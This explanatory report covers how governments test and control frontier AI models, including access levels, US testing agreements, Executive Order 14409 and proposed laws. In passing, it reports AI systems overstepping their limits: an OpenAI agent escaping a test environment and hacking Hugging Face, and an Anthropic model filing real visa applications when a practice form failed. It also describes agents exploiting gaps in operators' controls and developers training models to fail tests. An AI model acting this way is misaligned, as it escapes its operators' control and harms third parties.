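# State examination, extraction and control of advanced AI models, and who oversees it

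## How governments examine advanced AI models

Governments examine AI models by testing, questioning or inspecting them. They mostly examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models. Britain and the United States each set up an institute for this work in 2023. By 2026 American officials were testing models that the public could not yet use, often in versions where the developer had removed some safety features. They mainly want to know whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make biological or chemical weapons, though governments also look into foreign influence, consumer protection and what models say about politics.

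### Models, weights and safeguards

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes in text as short pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and a frontier model has billions or more. Training adjusts the weights, first on an enormous body of text and then on examples of the behaviour the developer wants. The finished weights are stored as a file. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

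For that reason, most of the leading American developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to it. Customers send prompts and see only the replies. Other developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These are called open-weight models.

Some safeguards against harmful use are in the model's weights, because the developer has trained it to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs, called classifiers, that screen prompts and replies. A developer can switch off the classifiers for a particular tester. To remove the refusals, it has to supply a different version of the model, usually one that never went through refusal training, known as a "helpful-only" model.

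Examining a model is different from extracting from it or controlling it. Suppose an agency asks an unreleased model to look for flaws in a widely used operating system, and the model finds one. Recording that the model can do this is examination. Keeping the flaw for the agency's own hacking operations without the developer's agreement is extraction, which means obtaining a model's weights, abilities or secret findings without the developer's informed consent. Barring the developer from selling the model is state control, the power to decide how a model behaves, who may use it or whether it is released. The US government used this power in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. The kind of access an examiner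 gets matters a great deal, because access good enough for examination is often good enough for extraction too.

### What each level of access gives a tester

Researchers usually classify access by how much of a model's internal workings a tester can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access (prompts in, replies out), grey-box access (a limited view of the model's internal workings) and white-box access (a full view, with the ability to retrain). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes the weights themselves in white-box access, but under Charnock and colleagues' scheme a tester can have white-box access through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. That difference is large when the tester is a government, so it makes sense to treat possession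 of the weights as a separate level.

The lowest level of access is the public product. A tester with an ordinary account learns what any member of the public can get out of the model, including which requests it refuses. These tests are a poor guide to what the model could do without its safeguards, and limits on the number of prompts per user may leave the tester with too few replies for a statistically sound result. They also come too late to affect the release. The tester can take away only the model's replies, but a large enough collection of them can be used to train a rival model, a technique called distillation.

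The next level is query access with reduced safeguards, normally before release. The tester still only sends prompts and reads replies, but the developer has turned off the classifiers or supplied a helpful-only model, and may also show the model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought". This lets the tester tell a refusal from an inability. If a normal model gives no useful answer about a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge or it may be refusing to share it, and these call for very different responses from a government. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so results depend heavily on their skill at drawing out the model's abilities. Charnock and colleagues report that prompting alone has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a secret trigger. They also point out that this access lets a tester obtain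 harmful help directly, since a malicious evaluator could have the helpful-only model assist with a cyberattack.

Internal access opens up the model's workings. One modest form of it is a view of the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, and a little arithmetic shows why testers want it. Say a model gives one particular dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only send prompts needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that reply even once, because 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 is roughly 0.95. A tester who can see the probabilities, and who already has the reply in mind, can multiply together the figures for its successive tokens and get the answer from a single pass. (This only works for replies that the tester can write down in advance.)

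Deeper forms of internal access let testers retrain the model on chosen data, to see whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability, or read and alter the activity inside the model while it runs. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which methods of this kind uncovered behaviour that prompting had missed. Testers can also be given documents, such as descriptions of the training data, the developer's own test results and transcripts of its attempts to break the safeguards. All of this access and information would be valuable to someone trying to steal the technology. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and fuller access might make it possible to reconstruct parts of the model or, at the extreme, its weights.

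Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with interfaces that never release the weights, visits to the developer's premises, audit trails, accounts that expire and non-disclosure agreements. That seems reasonable for the private evaluators they mostly have in mind, whom a developer can sue or decline to invite back. A non-disclosure agreement seems less likely to restrain an intelligence agency working under classification.

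With a full copy of the weights, the tester can do everything above for as long as it likes, with nobody watching. This helps with some government work, because an official checking whether a model knows how to build a nuclear weapon may be unable to show the developer the questions, which are secret. But the developer does not want its most valuable file on someone else's computers. One technical compromise is a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment where the questions can be put to the model without either side seeing what the other has supplied. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before they can be relied on at scale. Without them, one side has to trust the other, and a developer that hands over the weights has given the state the whole model.

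The time evaluators have with a model matters almost as much as the depth of their access. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with European AI law, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. The British institute and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But if testing takes longer, the developer may keep changing the model, so that the version released differs from the version tested. The Code is vaguer about depth of access. It calls for "appropriate" access, which could mean anything from prompting alone to full internal access.

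### Three ways in, and who uses them

A government can ask the developer for access, use the public product without identifying itself, or compel cooperation by law. The method it chooses largely determines which level of access it gets.

A government can get any level of access to a model that the developer agrees to grant, including before release. However, the developer sets the terms and knows when the test is coming. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that outside access in general depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to prompting.

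Officials can examine a model covertly with just an account. An official who poses as an ordinary customer sees what customers see, and the developer has no chance to prepare a special version. However, the official gets only the lowest level of access, after release and with all the safeguards on. Open-weight models are the exception, because a government can obtain the complete model without anyone's permission. The American testing centre evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026, according to its parent agency, NIST.

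In the United States, the government can more easily compel access to a developer's papers and people than to its models. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reviewed the statutes that a president might use to force developers to hand over a model for testing and found none that fits well. The most likely candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed so that the government could direct industry in an emergency. It lets officials gather information from companies, including by inspecting "books, records and properties", but officials usually use this power to find weak points in military supply chains, and Ball and Frazier doubt that it covers compulsory tests of commercial models. Their review is preliminary, and they favour a voluntary scheme. President Biden did base a testing requirement on the Act in 2023, but President Trump rescinded that order in 2025.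 Legislatures can still pass new laws, as the EU has done.

In the United States, the main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, was later renamed CAISI, and in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and checking foreign models for backdoors. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

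The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models before and after release. In spring 2026, it found that Anthropic's Mythos model could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. Ball and Frazier estimate that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gave the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals-intelligence service, a role in examining advanced AI models. The NSA's director sets the secret threshold of hacking ability at which a model falls under the order's testing scheme and decides which models cross it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

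Other bodies work chiefly through legal powers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can issue civil investigative demands, which compel recipients to provide documents or testimony before any lawsuit. State attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer laws. On 3 August 2026, fifteen of them, all Republicans, asked OpenAI to preserve its records of an incident in which its AI system escaped a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, so it is more likely to review the agencies that examine models than the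 models themselves. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, requires a security assessment, which covers political content, before a company may offer a chatbot to the general public.

### The American testing agreements

The voluntary system in the United States began on 29 August 2024, when the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each memorandum provided for access to the company's major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. None of this was legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

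The centre's testing with Anthropic exposed ways around the company's safeguards, which Anthropic then fixed, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). This is a second-hand account in the trade press, but it describes the sort of result the memoranda were meant to produce.

The Trump administration kept the arrangement but changed its emphasis. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 put the centre in charge of national-security assessments of AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to match. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* judged that the core function had stayed much the same, but the two official announcements suggest slightly more change. In 2024 NIST wrote about safety research and methods for mitigating risks, while in 2026 it wrote about national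 security, testing in classified environments and a clear understanding in government of "the state of international AI competition".

On 5 May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements. A month earlier, Anthropic had revealed Mythos, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws with little human help, and had declined to make it generally available. Newspapers were reporting that the White House might make pre-release review compulsory.

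NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest official account of what the agreements allow. The centre may evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so much of the work is at the second level of access or above. Evaluators from elsewhere in government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback. NIST did not say whether classified testing ever involves a copy of the weights on government machines, which is probably the most important thing for a developer worried about extraction to know.

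By that date the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. That figure is not a count of models tested before release, because NIST included post-release assessments and other research. It said only that the total included some state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased.

Companies can withdraw from the agreements at any time, and CAISI can neither delay a release nor subpoena records, as The Next Web noted in its report on the signings. A developer that found its own model alarming could lawfully withhold it from the testers and sell it. Ball and Frazier expect companies to cooperate anyway, because none wants to have skipped testing before a wave of cyberattacks, and because a working voluntary scheme is the best protection against a compulsory one.

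The invitation also comes with some pressure. In June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement, and administration officials were emailing the company to press for one, according to The Straits Times. Meta replied that it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon.

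## The case for early, secret examination by security agencies

CAISI, a small civilian office, leads the testing of American models under its agreements. Another view is that security agencies should lead, test models before release, and keep most of what they learn secret. The bluntest public demand came in August 2026, when Tim Kosiba, the deputy director of the NSA, told a conference, "We want access to all the models," as Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reported. He did not say what kind of access he meant, and the NSA already uses some models in its own work.

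Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, holds a milder version of this view. He wants candid talks in which companies keep the government informed at each step without slowing their work, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Neither man has publicly argued for every part of the view. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, comes closest to putting the view into practice.

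### Why the tests might need to be secret

The danger of a hacking skill depends on what it can break, and often only people with security clearances know that. Suppose a model gets better at finding flaws in one make of industrial controller. A civilian tester would see a small gain in an obscure skill. An intelligence agency may know that the controller is part of a missile-warning system, or that a foreign government has spent months trying to break into it. The agency could not explain its alarm to the tester without revealing the weakness. The NSA also has long experience of breaking into foreign networks, so it can judge whether an ordinary criminal could do what the model does or only a few states could.

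Publishing a test can help attackers and make the test less reliable. Good tests of hacking ability consist of realistic attacks, and a table of results shows attackers which model to use for which job. The administration seems to have had this in mind when it halted CAISI's public reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* links that decision to fears about cyberattacks and biological weapons. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold could also train its model to fail the published tasks while leaving the underlying skill intact. Even an honest developer may accidentally include the questions in training text gathered from the internet, and its model's score would then reflect memory as well as skill.

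These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but weaker reasons to hide the threshold for passing. Publishing the threshold in general terms, such as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, would let developers know where they stand while revealing almost nothing to a foreign government. A very precise threshold might reveal which defences the NSA considers weak, so keeping some of the detail secret is defensible too.

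Early testing also gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. Anthropic's Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. An attacker with the same model could have found many of them too. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Anthropic gave a preview to 150 organisations and experts in cyber defence so that they could patch first. Another developer might not do the same. If the government sees every such model before release, it can warn the owners of vulnerable systems whatever the developer prefers.

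Secrecy makes this harder, though. A software company cannot fix a flaw it doesn't know about, but each organisation told of a flaw could leak it, so someone has to decide whom to warn.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three departments 60 days to build a classified benchmark, a secret standard set of tests. The departments are the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA's director) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency). The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme, although the case for secret testing applies to biological weapons at least as well.

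The same officials determine the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War. The order does not make entirely clear whether this means the threshold, the decision about each model or both. The Federation of American Scientists takes it to mean both, and the NSA's director probably makes the final decision in practice under any of these readings. NIST has a say in designing the scheme, but the order does not list it among those the director must consult on designations.

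Developers may never learn the result, because the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A developer that joins the voluntary framework can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, but the order does not require anyone to tell a developer that has not joined.

The order gives the government a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give it to "other trusted partners". News reports usually describe this window as the 30 days before release, which would put it later. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three. The order also does not set how long the partners have the model before the general public, which presumably gets it last, so the amount of notice defenders get is not fixed. If the partners receive the model on day 30 and the public on day 60, a power company among the partners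 has a month to find and patch its own flaws. If the public release follows on day 31, the company has one day, plus any information the government has passed on in the meantime.

The government and the developers jointly choose the trusted partners, aiming to strengthen critical infrastructure. Being chosen is worth money because the partners can use the most capable models before their competitors do. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that this could create a tiered market.

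The order sets up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse under the Treasury to turn discoveries into patches by checking reported flaws and coordinating the distribution of fixes. The argument about warning time depends heavily on this clearinghouse. However, the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same paper notes that a federal store of sensitive model details and cyber threat data would itself attract hackers.

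Any access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, but the order leaves the terms to be negotiated later. It also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to sue under a contract or a statute.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This stops officials from using that part of the order as the legal basis for a licence, but it does not limit the powers agencies have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The administration used other powers when it made Anthropic suspend foreign access to its models in the same month. Defense One calls the clause an explicit prohibition, which goes further than the text.

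### From 90 days to 30

The order changed a good deal before it reached Trump. In early May 2026 the White House was considering a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments deployed them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). That plan covered only models for government use.

A broader draft followed later in the month. It reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model before release. It also gave CAISI a formal mandate and required developers of the most powerful systems to report to the government, according to The Next Web's account of a text obtained by Axios. Allies of Silicon Valley inside the administration objected that the draft repeated President Biden's approach. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, saying he did not want to get in the way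 of America's lead over China.

The June version cut the window from 90 days to 30, dropped the reporting requirements and did not name CAISI. David Sacks, a White House adviser who had reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the shorter window "a game changer" because it let companies comply without delaying their releases. He may well be right, since developers run their own final checks in the weeks before a launch and the government can run its own at the same time.

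But the cut makes it harder for the scheme to achieve its own purpose. When Trump signed the order, Anthropic had already kept Mythos from general release since April, longer than the government's whole window. The order's possible gaps, according to the Congressional Research Service, include a review too short to find the risks, criteria that are too narrow, and developers that decline to take part.

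### A label that developers cannot refuse

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected on the day of the signing that the NSA applies the label using a benchmark developers can neither see nor contest. He wrote that developers can refuse to hand over a model, but they can't refuse the label.

He is correct about the text of the order. A defender of the scheme can reply that governments routinely assess dangerous products without asking the manufacturer, and that the label imposes no duty on anyone. The label also works partly as a recommendation, because another section of the order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered frontier models where appropriate. In addition, the NSA cannot easily run its benchmark on an unreleased model that the developer refuses to share, so a developer that stays out will mostly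 face designation after release, when the review window has closed.

This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the label's consequences may come from elsewhere. Ropes & Gray observes that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become the expected standard of care, and that companies which don't take part may face informal pressure or damage to their reputation. An insurer or a large customer could reasonably ask why a company had kept a covered model from the NSA. Companies can still release a model without government review, so Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, overstated the case when he called the emerging system a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). But a developer could still lose business over a judgement whose basis it has never seen. The agencies could remove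 much of this problem, without publishing any test questions, by telling every designated developer its result and letting the developer's security-cleared staff dispute it.

### The August framework

Officials met the order's 1 August deadline for designing the voluntary framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). A White House official confirmed this on 3 August without giving details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials showed the document to a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

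Outsiders know about the framework only from unnamed people at or close to that meeting. The White House has not published the text and did not let attendees scan or photograph it, so some of these accounts rely on memory. The fullest account, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, says the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition. One person involved said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September that the definition amounts to the government saying "you know what I mean".

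Officials from several parts of government review each model. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees" have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a real constraint on a company that relies on its newest model for its own research. The word could also mean government employees. It is unclear from the accounts whose computers the model is on, and therefore whether the government ever holds a copy of the weights.

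Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. The advantage is that reviewers test roughly what the public will get, but the examination then happens later than the argument for it requires. A developer who learns of a serious problem in the last month before launch can do little except postpone the launch or tighten the safeguards. Models can also do damage before anyone considers releasing them. An unreleased model powered some of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, and a review of launch-ready models would probably have come too late to prevent that.

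It is also unclear how many companies use the framework. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies that had not attended the briefing would stay out because they knew too little about the framework. Kosiba's remarks later in August did not show that any company had yet submitted an unreleased model.

### Why leave out open-weight models?

The framework excludes open-weight models and reportedly says that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. This departs from the June order, which defines a covered frontier model by its hacking ability and does not mention whether its weights are public.

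The exclusion makes little difference in the case of Chinese developers. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, one of a series of open-weight models that rival the best American systems, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Moonshot was never likely to give the NSA a preview, and the agency can presumably still run its benchmark on the published weights, since the order's passage on the benchmark covers "AI models" in general.

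American developers of open-weight models, by contrast, could take part, and their models arguably need a preview more than closed ones do. If OpenAI learns a week after a launch that criminals are misusing a closed model, it can tighten the classifiers or withdraw the model. A developer that has published its weights can do neither, so a warning can change what attackers get only if it comes before release. Under the framework as reported, an American company could publish an open-weight model with Mythos's hacking capabilities without giving defenders any notice.

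The administration's stated reasons are mostly about trade and growth. According to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said on the day of the White House meeting that he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. He also argued that any regulatory regime would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. That may be a good argument against compulsory rules, but the framework is voluntary, so inviting open-weight developers would have restricted nobody. Excluding these developers may not help them either. Nolan found that some companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model, and that some people feared customers would switch to closed models that looked "government-approved".

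So the exclusion fits the administration's wish to spread American technology better than it fits the order's security purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the government to review both kinds of model, though he wants the reviews to be mandatory.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. "Super intelligence" has been the administration's official term for AI since late September. Clayton chairs the Force, so the head of American intelligence now also coordinates federal AI policy. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation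 of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

The Force's first case came within days. Anthropic disclosed that a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form during a test. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, and that the department processed none of them. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm.

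The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes how it divided the work:

- Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the White House accord of September, in which six companies promised internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by their boards.
- Michael is building a system through which companies warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).
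- The president's science advisers will report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability".

The Force's charter, as described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, requires its report to Trump to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. The charter also proposes examining whether companies should be legally required to notify the government of security incidents. The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

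Although the Force is under an intelligence chief, it has so far shown little public interest in secret testing. It has focused on incidents, which is sensible because the August framework leaves out so much. Government reviewers who see a model in its last month before launch learn nothing about what it did in training, whereas a prompt report of the visa applications in May might have prevented the ones in August. Clayton has said that the public wants to know that the government is "the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. He cited the visa case as a reason to consider compulsory reporting, which would go beyond anything in the June order.

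On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance with ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The guidance introduces the term "SI control incident" for a significant action that an agent takes without being instructed to and that compromises its operator's controls or policies. It advises companies to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit gaps in their security, and to build ways to stop them quickly.

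On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate AI prosecutions and serve as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). The Force had apparently issued no report or recommendations by late November. Its deadline is in the first half of February 2027, and the exact date depends on whether the 120 days run from Trump's announcement or from the adoption of the charter.

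## The case for examination required by law

The August framework depends on developers agreeing to take part, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to stay out. Some politicians therefore want Congress to make examination compulsory. The most active is Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey. After Trump signed the June order, Gottheimer argued in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* that Anthropic's handling of Mythos had shown how responsible developers work with the government, but that not every developer could be trusted to do the same.

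Someone can support mandatory examination and still want the tests to be secret. Gottheimer agrees with Kosiba that the NSA should examine the models, but differs from the administration on whether a company may refuse.

### What a statute would change

A developer can lawfully withdraw from the CAISI agreements and sell a model that its own tests have shown to be dangerous. A statute could require developers to submit such models for examination and penalise them for launching without doing so. It would also help cautious developers by imposing the same wait on their competitors. Currently, a company that volunteers for a 30-day review risks losing a month to a competitor that skips it.

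A good statute also limits the examiner by setting out what officials may demand, how long they have, what they must do with the information and how a company can challenge them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, contrasts such a process with official discretion, which depends on relationships and too often on politics. She describes the weeks after the June order as informal, with no published criteria or timetable. During that time the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. De Mooy thinks the companies probably cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them. If she is right, American developers already face some compulsion, and a statute would set rules for it.

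The rules could be public even if the tests were secret. De Mooy points to export controls, under which the government published technical limits, such as the key length of encryption software, but kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations from the published limits. The reasons for hiding a test of hacking ability don't apply to a deadline or a right of appeal. Yet in October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the administration's framework covered and who could see the document.

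### How far the Defense Production Act reaches

A president who wanted compulsory examination without a new law would probably turn to the Defense Production Act. Title I of the Act lets the government put its own contracts ahead of private ones and, at least on paper, allocate materials and facilities. Title III provides subsidies and purchases. Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. A person who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

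The Commerce Department's surveys of defence supply chains rely on section 705, and the last one to cover the AI industry was in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used the Act much more ambitiously. Companies that were developing powerful "dual-use" models, or intended to, had to keep the government informed about three things:

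- how they were training the model and protecting the training from interference;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they were protecting them;
- how the model performed in red-teaming, in which testers try to make it do harm.

The order did not name section 705, but the Institute infers from the order's wording and later official statements that this was the main power involved. The Commerce Department said it had begun collecting the information by late January 2024. It had published few details by the time the Institute wrote.

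A company could have met all three demands without giving officials access to the model, which helps explain why lawyers disagree about the Act. Two popular objections to the order are that the Act is about production rather than restriction and that AI is not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI found both legally dubious. But it thought the order was unusual, because earlier surveys covered an industry at a single point in time while this one required reports indefinitely. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush complained that even ordinary peacetime surveys under section 705 would intrude on American businesses.

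Ball and Frazier's doubts are about a more demanding use of the Act, requiring a company to submit the model itself. They think Title VII exists mainly to help officials administer the rest of the Act, so it is a poor basis for sweeping new powers.

Both analyses could be correct. Section 705 probably supports a demand for existing test results, and perhaps for documents about training. Its support weakens as the demand moves from information about a model to access to the model itself. A government lawyer could argue that the weights are "property" open to inspection, but a company could make a good reply that officials have traditionally inspected property to find out what a factory can produce.

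Section 705 also gives the government no obvious way to delay a release. The government would have to stretch the meaning of Title I to do that. The Institute describes how officials might allocate scarce computer chips only to companies that met licensing conditions, or order other companies to put different work ahead of dangerous models. The Institute considers this unlikely and notes that no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

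Much of the Act, including section 705, also expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Congress extended it in December 2025, but only to 30 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Trump used the Act's financing powers to support oil production on 22 October, so Congress had presumably renewed at least those powers by then. An examination system that relied on the Act would need Congress to keep renewing it.

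The Act's breadth creates a different problem for companies. In November 2026 Pentagon leaders discussed using it to press the chipmaker Nvidia to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to a Washington Post story relayed by Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. One official said the Act could serve as a warning, because the government could make Nvidia move production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place. If the story is accurate, officials saw the Act as a useful threat even where it gave them no clear power to get what they wanted. A developer might therefore reasonably prefer a narrow law on AI testing.

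### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced a bill for such a law on 18 September 2026 and introduced it in the House on 10 November. Their American AI Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to write regulations for covered models, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, as MeriTalk reports. Before first releasing a covered model, and again before deploying a substantially modified version, developers would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

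The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The June order is narrower and covers only hacking. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the NSA's access as "full". That could mean anything from prompting the model without its safeguards to having a copy of its weights, so the definition of access may matter more to companies than the length of the review.

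The NSA would have 30 days to review a submitted model and could extend that once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, so they would in effect be conditions for release. Gottheimer told CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill* that the government should test new models and either approve them or ask for changes "before they get let out into the wild".

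If the government misses its deadline, the developer may deploy the model anyway. This protection is valuable because the NSA could otherwise block a model indefinitely by never finishing its review. But the models that are hardest to assess would be the most likely to reach the public without a completed review. An obviously weak model takes little time to clear, while one with a subtle and dangerous ability might take months. An agency running out of time might also issue sweeping recommendations on day 59 to be safe. Congress could reduce both problems by letting the NSA ask a judge for more time when it has specific evidence of danger.

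The right to contest a decision may be harder to guarantee than the deadline. Companies can normally comment on draft regulations and challenge the final version in court. Contesting a single NSA recommendation would be harder, since the evidence would often be classified and American judges tend to defer to the executive on national security. A developer would need some way for its own security-cleared staff or lawyers to see the evidence, because otherwise it could not read the findings it had a formal right to contest.

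### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a different kind of legal requirement in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which they introduced in the US Senate on 29 September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, within 90 days of becoming law.

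The bill applies to any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A threshold like this is easy to check, but it becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The bill would not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if it were better at hacking than any person or other model. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

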